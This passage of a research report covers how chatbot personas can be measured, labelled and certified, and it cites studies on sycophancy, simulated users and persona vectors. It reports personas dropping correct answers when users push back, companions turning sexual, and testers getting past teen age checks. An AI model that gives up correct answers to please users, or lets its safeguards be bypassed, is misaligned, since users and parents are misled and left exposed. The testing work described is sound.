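Even the order of the questions can change a model's scores. In *CAPE* (2025), grouping them by trait shifted the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, though not those of two GPT models. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work from the same year in which paraphrasing and the preceding conversation also changed scores. Self-reports can also stay nearly steady while observers' ratings fall. In *Stable Personas*, the most intense personas' self-ratings rose by 0.20 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns of the conversations, while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt was written.

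### The case for questionnaires

The best evidence in favor of questionnaires comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests, using 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies. Models that had only learned to continue text gave useless answers. Larger models trained to follow instructions did well, and GPT-4o's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90.

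The researchers also checked the questionnaire scores against what the models wrote. They used adjectives to set personalities at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high on a trait, and had four models write social media posts in character. Separate software rated the personality in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence with the same main conclusions.

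This is good evidence that a questionnaire can predict how a persona sounds. The result is partly to be expected, because a prompt that describes someone as extremely anxious will produce both anxious answers and anxious posts. The models also wrote single posts, with no user to disagree with them. A questionnaire could therefore reasonably support a "cheerful" label, but it provides very little evidence about whether the cheerful persona will correct a user's mistake about medicine.

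It may be simpler to measure tone by asking the people who talk to the chatbot. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose, developed in three experiments with 395 participants. In the third experiment it gave encouraging results, while a standard questionnaire designed for people had poor reliability. But users can rate only what they notice, and in Naveed and Fain's experiment, the people who talked to the hard-sycophantic persona trusted it about as much as the default.

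### Simulated users

Fixed messages test a persona's first reply well. A real user's later messages depend on what the persona has said, so testers increasingly have a second language model play the user.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users bring 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel to 20 models. Each simulated user had a private card describing its needs and habits, which the chatbot never saw. A neutral user without a card was the reference. In five of the six fields, every user started from the same question and the same saved reply, so any differences had to arise later. Users could end the conversation when they had had enough.

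The choice of user made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of 132 customer-service tasks when the user was prone to self-doubt, but 72.0% of the same tasks when the user kept asking for reasons. In finance, neutral users left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for users with cards, so a tester who used only neutral users would have learned little about how those chatbots answer a second question.

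In this study the researchers varied the user, but a test for a persona label must vary the chatbot too. Each simulated user would have to talk to both the persona and the default chatbot. Reusing the saved first reply wouldn't work, because the persona's first reply is part of what is being tested, but both conversations could start from the same user message.

In the five fields where Deng and colleagues judged whole conversations, the simulated users followed their cards and facts in 95.7% of conversations. That is reassuring about the software, but simulated users can follow their instructions and still not behave like real people. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users aren't a representative sample and that they haven't shown them to be equivalent to people.

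Other work gives specific reasons for doubt:

- *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that one person's behavior varies more between situations than people vary from one another. It proves, under two assumptions, that simulated users with fixed profiles will always miss whatever is distinctive about how a particular group behaves in its own situation.
- The models in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) played patients from published cases. They overshot the severity of the real cases, and in four of five models their scores rose further during a neutral conversation.
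- Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaEval*, still consider studies with real users the most reliable and want simulations checked against them. They also stopped their chatbot conversations at eight turns, which would probably be too few to find a failure like Good Rudi's.

The simulated patients were also suspiciously consistent. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs produced exactly the same score. The runs are therefore more like repeated interviews with one patient than a sample of 50 patients.

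### Measurement inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internal activity can use it to measure a trait. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with two small open models in *Persona vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a trait, and it is found with the same subtraction that developers use to make a persona sarcastic.

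To measure sycophancy, Izawa and colleagues describe a procedure in which the tester writes five pairs of instructions, one in each pair encouraging flattery and the other discouraging it. The tester puts 20 questions to the model under each instruction, which gives 200 answers. The tester then subtracts the model's average activity for the other answers from its average for the flattering ones to get a vector. In a new conversation, the tester measures how far the model's activity points in the direction of that vector. To check that the vector is related to flattery, the tester can add it to the model's activity and see whether the model starts to flatter.

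The measurement has an advantage over reading replies because the vector becomes active before the model writes anything. Anthropic also used the measurement to search training examples and found some that a judge model had not flagged. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual role play activated the sycophancy vector, which a provider of companion chatbots would want to know.

Persona vectors predict some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how well scores from these vectors could use the system prompt to predict how strongly a chatbot would express a trait. The scores explained 73–90% of the variation for traits such as empathy, formality and funniness, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for made-up facts. Like questionnaires, the vectors did best on qualities users could notice for themselves in a few minutes.

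A single vector may also miss part of a trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy formed two separate clusters inside two small models, and that detectors trained on one cluster did poorly on the other. Personas also usually combine several traits. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), when two traits are combined, both can stay strong, one can suppress the other, or both can weaken. Separate measurements of "sarcastic" and "caring" might therefore not accurately describe a persona that is supposed to be both.

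Outsiders can't use the method on a model whose internal activity the provider keeps private. Like the forecasts of side effects, it also needs someone to name the trait first, so it would not have found the goblins. A persona vector seems most useful for choosing which conversations people should read. It doesn't measure the share of conversations in which the persona flatters the user, which a label would need.

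### Rare behavior

Suppose a tester holds 300 conversations with a companion and none of them turns sexual. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean conversations show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. If the companion turns sexual in 1 conversation in 1,000, the chance that the tester sees it at least once in 300 is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%.

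A provider needs about 30,000 conversations with each persona, all without the behavior being tested, to claim that the behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000. That is 210,000 conversations for ChatGPT's default and six presets, and about 17 million for all 567 combinations of style and characteristics. Even at a rate below 1 in 10,000, a companion that holds a million conversations a day could turn sexual in almost 100 of them.

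The conversations have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a tester writes 100 scripts and runs each 300 times, the resulting 30,000 conversations mostly show how the persona responds to those 100 scripts. A dangerous topic that isn't in any of the scripts will never come up.

Comparing a persona with the default also takes many conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that the persona insults users in 3% of 1,000 conversations and the default does so in 2% of another 1,000. If the two sets are independent, the difference of 1 point has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the persona may be no ruder than the default. With 10,000 conversations each, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points and the difference is clear. Pairing the conversations by their opening message will often narrow the margin further.

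### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People won't read 30,000 conversations per persona, so a judge model will score most of them, and it will make mistakes. Testers can correct for these mistakes if people have labelled a sample of the same conversations. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (Se), which is the share of real events it flags, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of clean conversations it passes.

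The rate that the judge reports, q, combines real events and false alarms:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate p gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 112 would contain a real event, and the judge would catch 101 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,888 clean conversations, so roughly half of its flags would be false alarms.

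The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the judge's specificity, which a small sample can't provide. If the specificity were 0.98, the same 2% would mean a true rate of zero. If it were any lower, the formula would give a negative rate, a limitation that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes for medical tests. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judging whether pairs of review comments were similar correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Those scores are good, but a judge with the same specificity would still flag about 3% of conversations with a persona that never misbehaved, so for rare behavior, people have to read everything the judge flags.

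Checking the flags removes false alarms but doesn't recover events the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a customer-transaction judge that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present, and concludes that a reported rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate. If a judge has sensitivity Se, the share of events it catches, and flags none in n conversations, the upper bound on the event rate rises from 3/n to 3/(Se × n). For 30,000 conversations without a flag, that bound is 1 in 9,000 at a sensitivity of 0.90 and 1 in 2,000 at 0.20.

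Running the default also helps here. If the judge is equally accurate on the persona and the default, its false alarms cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, and the tester only has to divide the observed difference by Se + Sp − 1. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats equal accuracy across models as an assumption, and it may well be false across personas. A judge could easily mistake Sassy's irony for an insult while scoring the default correctly. The labelled sample should therefore include conversations with each persona.

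### Whose conversations the rate describes

The main weakness of every rate is that it depends on which users are in the test, and running more conversations or correcting for the judge's errors can't fix that. Suppose a companion turns sexual in 0.1% of conversations with ordinary users, 1% with vulnerable users and 10% with users who keep trying to make it do so (invented figures). The overall rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by each group's share of the conversations. If the shares are 97%, 2% and 1%, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If they are 80%, 10% and 10%, the same companion's overall rate is about 1.2%, more than five times as high.

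The obvious source of ordinary users' messages is the provider's record of conversations. Outside testers have to use public collections, whose users may be unusual. People who choose a villain persona probably send it different messages from those they would send the default. Sending the same messages to both shows what the persona changes, but to find out what its users encounter, the provider has to sample conversations with that persona, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins.

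Vulnerable users are a small part of such a sample, so an average can hide a problem like the extra errors the warm models made when users were sad. A tester can't ethically send distressed teenagers to a companion to see whether it harms them, but vulnerable users are also the hardest to imitate. A model may exaggerate an illness, as the simulated patients show. Messages written or checked by clinicians would probably be better, though someone would still have to compare them with what real patients write.

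Results for persistent users depend on how hard those users try. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, simulated clients challenged advice on one finance question without offering any new facts. Across models, the chatbots withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the expert scoring guide. A test that ended with the first reply would have counted all 17 as correct. Wei and colleagues set out to provoke unsafe answers on character platforms, so their rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A rate for persistent users is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number and kind of attempts.

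If a companion is offered to 13-year-olds, many teenagers will try to get around its limits, and their parents will want to know how often they succeed. A provider might object that persistent users get what they ask for. That is reasonable when an adult spends an hour coaxing Sassy into swearing, but much less convincing when the users are teenagers.

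## What a persona label should say

Testing a persona produces a spreadsheet of rates, but someone choosing from a menu may look at its label for only a few seconds. To compare ways of fitting the results into that space, take an invented persona, a sarcastic adviser on money, work and personal plans. Its test results are also invented. Suppose a tester held 1,000 conversations of ten exchanges for each row of this table, and the same number with the default:

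| Behavior in a conversation | Sarcastic adviser | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a sarcastic remark | 84% | 2% |
| Points out a serious flaw, if the user's plan has one | 90% | 65% |
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 9% | 25% |
| Jokes about the problem when the user is upset | 22% | 1% |
| Insults the user | 4% | 0.5% |
| Swears | 3% | 0% |

### The same persona in four formats

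An age rating would reduce all of this to one number. Apple could rate an app with only this persona 9+, because the persona swears infrequently. A parent could predict from that rating that the persona avoids explicit sex and constant swearing, but not that it would joke about an upset child's problem in roughly one conversation in five. An adult looking for an adviser would learn almost nothing from the rating.

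A label could simply list descriptors, such as "sarcasm, insults, mild swearing". Users would know what kinds of remarks to expect, but they couldn't tell that sarcasm appears in 84% of conversations and insults in only 4%. The list also omits that this persona finds more flaws and gives in less, which is the best reason to choose it.

The table of differences lets users predict the most, at least if they already know the default. But it doesn't show what the sarcasm sounds like, or whether "insult" means "lazy" or something much crueler. It also looks complete, so readers can't tell, for example, that nobody tested romantic role play.

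Example replies show the tone immediately. The adviser might answer a question about a café plan with, "You've budgeted for a neon sign but not for rent. Bold." It might tell a user who has just lost a job, "Well, that's your mornings free." The second reply shows users how the persona could hurt them, but not how likely it is to do so. A provider would also be tempted to print the café joke and leave out the reply about the lost job.

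People generalize from examples to things the examples don't cover. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 cases in which people used a model's right or wrong answers to judge where else it would succeed. These judgments followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance didn't always match them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could even do worse on the questions people chose for them. A sharp reply about rent might similarly lead someone to trust the adviser on tax law. Providers could reduce this problem by choosing the examples at random from the test and including one from each important situation.

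### Turning a rate into a word

Many readers would probably prefer "often" to "22%". A provider needs thresholds to convert rates into words. Suppose "rarely" means fewer than 1 conversation in 100, "sometimes" means 1 to just under 10, "often" means 10 to 50, and "usually" means more than 50. The adviser is then usually sarcastic, often jokes when the user is upset, and sometimes insults people.

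If the provider extended "rarely" to 5%, it could advertise that the same persona "rarely insults users". It could also keep the thresholds but count replies instead of conversations. If each of the ten replies were equally likely to contain an insult, 4% would become about 0.4%, and the label would change from "sometimes" to "rarely" without any change in the persona. A reader can therefore interpret the word only if the provider publishes both the threshold and what it counted.

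Official bodies don't agree on what words like "likely" mean either. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means a probability of 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO.

Patients who are told only that a side effect is "common" can greatly overestimate the risk. On a scale that the European Commission published in 1998, reproduced in *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients. The adviser's insults, which occur in one in 25 conversations, would be "common" on this scale. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which those who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on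 average, compared with 8.1% for those who got the number. Someone who read a persona label the same way would expect insults in about a third of conversations.

In the ten trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, people also overestimated risks given as numbers, though by less than risks described in words. Only 9% to 50% of people shown numbers gave the correct figure afterwards, in the trials that reported this.

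Publishing the thresholds on a separate page would help very little. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words such as "likely". Without help, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%, but a link to a table or a pop-up explanation made little difference. In a pilot, only four of 12 people noticed the pop-up.

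Adding a word to a number can still do harm. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding words to the numbers raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. The reviewers advise against letting the word dominate the number. A persona label could follow that advice by printing the number first and using the word only to help people scan the list.

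Frequency words can also hide uncertainty and real differences. The adviser drops correct answers in 9% of the relevant conversations, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the true rate could count as "sometimes" or "often". For a harmful behavior, the provider should use the more serious word. But "often" would also describe the default, which drops correct answers in 25% of conversations, almost three times the adviser's rate. The label should therefore also include a comparison with the default.

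### Model cards, privacy labels and tags

Model cards are the closest existing design. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish one or two pages with each trained model, listing its version, date, intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results and caveats. They also wanted separate results for different groups of people and different conditions, much as the adviser's label needs a separate figure for upset users.

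It is less clear that ordinary people can use a model card. The experts interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) all doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand one or know how to act on it. The researchers then built an interactive version with less jargon, a short summary and a box for trying out sentences. Of 20 non-expert analysts, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the analysts' own reports rather than a test of their understanding. In one of the medicine trials that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 80 people compared leaflets with and without a headline section. They liked the headlines, but the headlines didn't help them find or understand the information.

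Developers also tend to leave the most useful parts out of model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". A voluntary persona label could easily have the same problem, with many disclaimers and few rates of behavior.

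The *Evaluation Cards* project (2026) combines scattered test results for 5,816 models into one record and offers separate views for researchers and other readers. Persona labels could copy this, with a few lines on the menu and the full results underneath.

Privacy labels are a better guide to those few lines. Kelley, Cesca, Bresee and Cranor (2009) designed a standard table for privacy policies, modelled on the nutrition label on food. Earlier work had found that people had trouble finding information in ordinary policies and didn't enjoy using them, according to an abstract published by the privacy think tank FPF. Cranor (2012) later listed the principles behind the design: a standard layout, standard wording, brevity and a link to more detail. If Amazon's label for Sassy and OpenAI's label for Cynical had the same rows, customers could compare the two personas. But a company would have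 to test a persona before filling in the rows, whereas it can fill in a privacy label from what it knows about its own data practices.

Tags cost almost nothing because users write them. The category tags on Character.AI help people find a character but don't show how often it will behave in a particular way. A persona label should distinguish "tested and not found" from "not tested". Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, makes a similar distinction. Its writers can state that none of the site's standard warnings apply, or they can choose not to use the warnings, so readers can tell a story without such content from one whose writer hasn't disclosed whether it has any.

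### A layered label for the sarcastic adviser

These designs suggest a label like this one, in which all the details are again invented:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Sarcastic adviser |
| Differences from the default | Mocks your plans, but finds more of their flaws. Gives in less when you argue. Often jokes about your problem when you are upset. |
| Descriptors (per 100 conversations of ten exchanges) | Sarcasm: 84 (usually). Jokes when you are upset: 22 (often). Insults: 4 (sometimes). Swearing: 3 (sometimes). |
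| Meaning of the words | Rarely: under 1 in 100. Sometimes: 1 to under 10. Often: 10 to 50. Usually: over 50. |
| When this may not hold | After about 20 work questions, it sounds more like the default. Your saved memories or instructions may also change its tone. |
| Not tested | Romantic role play; languages other than English |
| Tested version | Model 4.2, tested on 3 November 2026 |

The menu would show the name and the three sentences. Users who open the label would see the remaining rows, with links to the full results and the randomly chosen replies. The warning about upset users belongs on the menu because people may not find it elsewhere. In one study of three medicine leaflets, users found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found.

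The name is deliberately dull. A provider might prefer "Savage", which would attract more attention, but users couldn't tell from it whether the persona gives advice at all.

Some evidence suggests that describing a chatbot's aims can change how people respond to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and 13.1 among those who saw only an "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal it, support rose by only 6.3 points.

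The "AI-generated" label failed even though almost everyone remembered seeing it, probably because nearly all the participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller notice gave them new information. It also made them rate the chatbot as colder, so companies probably won't volunteer such notices. The experiment tested one short conversation with a persuasive chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about menus of personas. The effect could also fade after people see the same notice many times.

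Providers should base a persona's label on tests of its behavior, not on its description of itself. In one test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pressure in different subjects. The average behavior of other models predicted which subjects would cause a model the most trouble better than the model's own forecasts did, though even that average was only modestly predictive (a correlation of 0.37). Models' descriptions of themselves were also mostly generic, so a label written by a persona might be plausible but would probably fit many other personas just as well.

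### An experiment to test the label

In a prediction test of this label, participants would be randomly split into two groups, one that sees the whole label and one that sees only the persona's name. Both groups would then predict which of two replies the persona would give to each of the same 20 new user messages.

The two replies need to be equally sarcastic, since otherwise anyone who had seen the persona's name could pick the sarcastic one. They should differ only in the behavior being tested. For example, one reply might mock an upset user's problem, while the other is just as sarcastic but takes the problem seriously. The researchers would sample the persona's real replies at random, so the real reply would be the mocking one in about 22% of these pairs.

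Suppose a sarcastic adviser mocks 22% of the time. People who saw only the name and assumed that it always mocks would be right 22% of the time. People who read the label would know that serious replies are more common, predict one every time and be right 78% of the time. For a behavior with rate p, the best score anyone can expect from knowing the rate alone is the larger of p and 1 − p. A score of 78% would therefore be excellent here, but poor for a behavior that occurs in 99% of conversations.

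To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% correct, a study needs about 1,470 independent answers in each group, or 74 people answering 20 questions each. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 150 people per group would be safer. Adding groups that each see only an age rating, a list of descriptors or example replies would show which format helps most.

The researchers should ask people how confident they are in each answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in which 28 people predicted a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing the model's explanation of an earlier answer raised people's accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A persona label with the same effect would arguably be worse than no label, because people would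 rely more on predictions that had barely improved.

*Neural Transparency* found a similar problem with trust. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then predicted its traits. They misjudged 11 of 15 traits, generally expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the model's internal activity indicated. Half then saw a chart of the measured traits. After chatting, this group trusted the chatbot more than the others did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7), but was no more confident about predicting its unintended behavior. Everyone made their predictions before the chart appeared, so the study can't show whether the chart would have made them more accurate. The researchers suggest developing a "nutritional label" for chatbots, and it would be sensible to run the experiment described here first.

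A persona label should have to pass on its most serious warning separately, as well as on average. A sarcastic persona's label fails if readers predict the sarcasm perfectly but don't expect jokes when they are upset. Understanding can vary within a single label. When US regulators tested a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, 98.2% of 710 people understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence right, which was to check the person, give the drug and call for help.

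### Labels or common minimums

Even a label that passes this test might be the wrong remedy. Some people want users to have a wide choice of personas and enough information to choose well. Others worry that labels make users and parents responsible for risks that the provider should have removed. They would start with safety standards for every persona, age checks, or a ban on some personas.

Ghosh and colleagues come close to the first position. They argue that a chatbot with one authoritative voice narrows people's thinking, and they would like users to see several personas side by side, such as a skeptic and an optimist. They also discuss letting users select, modify and add personas. They don't propose labels as a safety measure, and they warn that users who choose freely may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. An accurate label could make this worse, because someone who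 wants a chatbot that gives in could read the sarcastic adviser's label and stay with the default.

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) takes the second position on companions for minors. After testing Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and others with experts from Stanford, the organization recommended that nobody under 18 use them and that companies do more to verify ages than ask users how old they are. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford group, said, "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them." The recommendation would apply however accurately a companion was labelled, though the organization doesn't oppose labels themselves and wants parents to know about these apps.

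Evidence on medicine labels supports putting safety standards first. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of labels and leaflets shaped by regulators. Better designs generally helped people find and understand information, but none of the studies directly showed fewer medication errors, harmful drug effects or deaths. Most hadn't measured these outcomes, so the labels may still have improved them. Even so, relying on a persona label alone to prevent serious harm would be unwise.

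Common Sense Media found that its testers easily got around the age limits and Character.AI's protections for teenagers. A parent whose child gets past an age check would still benefit from an accurate description of the personas the child can then use.

For most personas, the two positions are compatible. An adult can reasonably choose between a sarcastic adviser and a gentle one, and a label helps with that choice. Nobody needs to choose whether a persona encourages self-harm, so a minimum standard for all personas should rule that out before anyone writes a label. Minimum standards also depend on the same tests as labels. For example, a rule that no persona for teenagers may turn sexual in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations is of little use unless someone measures the rate.

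Common Sense Media and supporters of informed choice would disagree about, for example, whether a 16-year-old should be allowed a friendly, non-romantic companion that has done well in every test. Common Sense Media would say no, partly because it considers emotional attachment itself a risk to teenagers. Supporters of informed choice would let the family read the label and decide. Better labels can't settle this, because even if both sides agree on how the companion behaves, they disagree about whether the attachment is harmful and who should decide.

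The sarcastic adviser needs both approaches. Its sarcasm, and perhaps its occasional insults, are a matter of taste for adults who have read the label. But it also joked about the problems of 22% of upset users, and few people who choose a sarcastic adviser for their business plans want it to mock them after a death in the family. The provider should try to stop those jokes, test the persona again and print the new rate. A label that only printed the 22% would be accurate, but users would have to remember the warning when they were upset and least likely to think of it.

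## Who could certify a persona label, and for how long

The provider of the sarcastic adviser chooses the test conversations, runs them and prints the results, and few users will hold 1,000 conversations to check. Certification could help, because an outside body would test the label and publicly vouch for its accuracy. But a certifier's statement can be worth very little, as happened with two well-known American seals.

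### TRUSTe

In the late 1990s a company called TRUSTe began certifying the privacy practices of websites, which could then display its seal. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified sites with others among roughly half a million of the web's most popular. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed and checked the site's downloads for spyware. (Edelman sat on its advisory board.)

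By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with the seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman's counts give 0.17% on the left and 0.38% on the right, so a visitor who knew them should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the sites that most need to look honest have the most reason to buy it. A companion app with a bad reputation among parents would have the same reason to buy an easy-to-get persona seal.

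In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. That shows TRUSTe screened its applicants, but not that the sites it certified were better than sites that never applied. A better defense is that its rules mostly concerned privacy policies and set no limit on spyware or the amount of email, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. They would probably read a persona seal the same way.

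TRUSTe also enforced its rules weakly. According to Edelman, it revoked two certifications in ten years and required no member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013, and of misrepresenting itself as a nonprofit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following year, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, banned further misrepresentations, and added reporting and record-keeping duties for its work on children's privacy, but the announced terms did not change who paid TRUSTe.

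A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, though the sample is too small to be sure that its sites were more trustworthy than average. BBBOnLine was also slow, with 631 certificates issued when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

### Energy Star

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products for the label. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star required independent verification for only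 four of the 20 and otherwise accepted the manufacturer's figures, much as app stores accept a developer's answers.

The program soon changed, and since 2011 an outside certifier has had to approve each product based on tests from a laboratory that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recognizes. Certifiers also re-test at least 5% or 10% of models each year, depending on the category. The EPA may choose up to half of these, and the certifier picks the rest at random, according to Energy Star. The manufacturer pays for the re-test and can dispute a failure before the product loses the label, according to Energy Star's *Verification Testing of Products*. The program publishes a list of disqualified products.

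Certifiers tested 1,218 product models in 2023, and 94% complied (Energy Star, 2024). The rate for all certified products may differ, because the EPA may nominate models it already suspects of failing. TRUSTe never had a comparable figure because it didn't routinely test members after certifying them.

Companies pay for certification under both the reformed Energy Star and TRUSTe, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. Under Energy Star, someone other than the manufacturer and its certifier can choose which products to re-test, and the public can see the failures.

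### Four possible certifiers

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Who pays | Sanctions | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider vouches for its own label | Complete, including unreleased versions | The provider | Only those of regulators, courts and app stores | A flattering label sells better |
| An industry body certifies by contract | Whatever the contract grants | Providers, through fees | Fines, loss of the seal | The body depends on the companies it judges |
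| A nonprofit tests from outside | The same as a customer's | Donors, grants or subscribers | Bad publicity | It may campaign on the issue it tests |
| A public authority licenses testers | Whatever the licensing rules require | Providers, taxpayers or both | Loss of the seal, and of the tester's licence | Testers want to keep their clients |

The first arrangement is the cheapest and the only one that could cover every persona soon, though it isn't really certification. An outside nonprofit is the hardest for the provider to influence, but it can't test a persona before release or see its system prompt, and the provider could block its accounts for sending thousands of scripted messages.

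An industry body can get much better access, and it doesn't need a new law. App stores could back it by refusing companion apps without a certified label, as console makers refuse games without an ESRB rating. But providers could pressure the body to keep its tests easy, because their fees fund it.

Licensed testers seem the best choice to certify personas open to minors, provided the authority assigns the tester. If providers choose, a tester who finds too many problems will lose work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The paper is right that a common fund would make testers less dependent on any one company. But it overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select, since Common Sense Media has published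 its own tests.

Governments haven't settled on how to assess AI systems. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals in the United States that range from licensed verification organizations to a single testing body or government approval before release. It also warns that New York City's 2021 law on auditing hiring software was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers did. A law on persona labels could fail the same way if it covered only swearing.

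Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that an accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence means. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict entry rules, but the omission is a real problem because a provider could meet the requirement by hiring the consultants who wrote its personas.

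### Assessments and grades for AI

Common Sense Media is the clearest example of outside testing. It assesses AI products against its own eight principles and rated AI companions "Unacceptable" for minors. Its *Social AI Companions* gives that rating to the whole category, and its separate *Character AI* assessment covers the entire platform rather than particular characters.

Testers who act as ordinary users can find faults that a questionnaire would miss. In Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI, some testers found that switching to voice mode removed the protections for teenagers. But the assessment gives examples of faults, not how often they occur, so a parent can't use it to compare two characters. Common Sense Media was also supporting bills on AI companions in California and New York when it published the ratings. Providers would certainly point this out, though it doesn't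 make the findings wrong.

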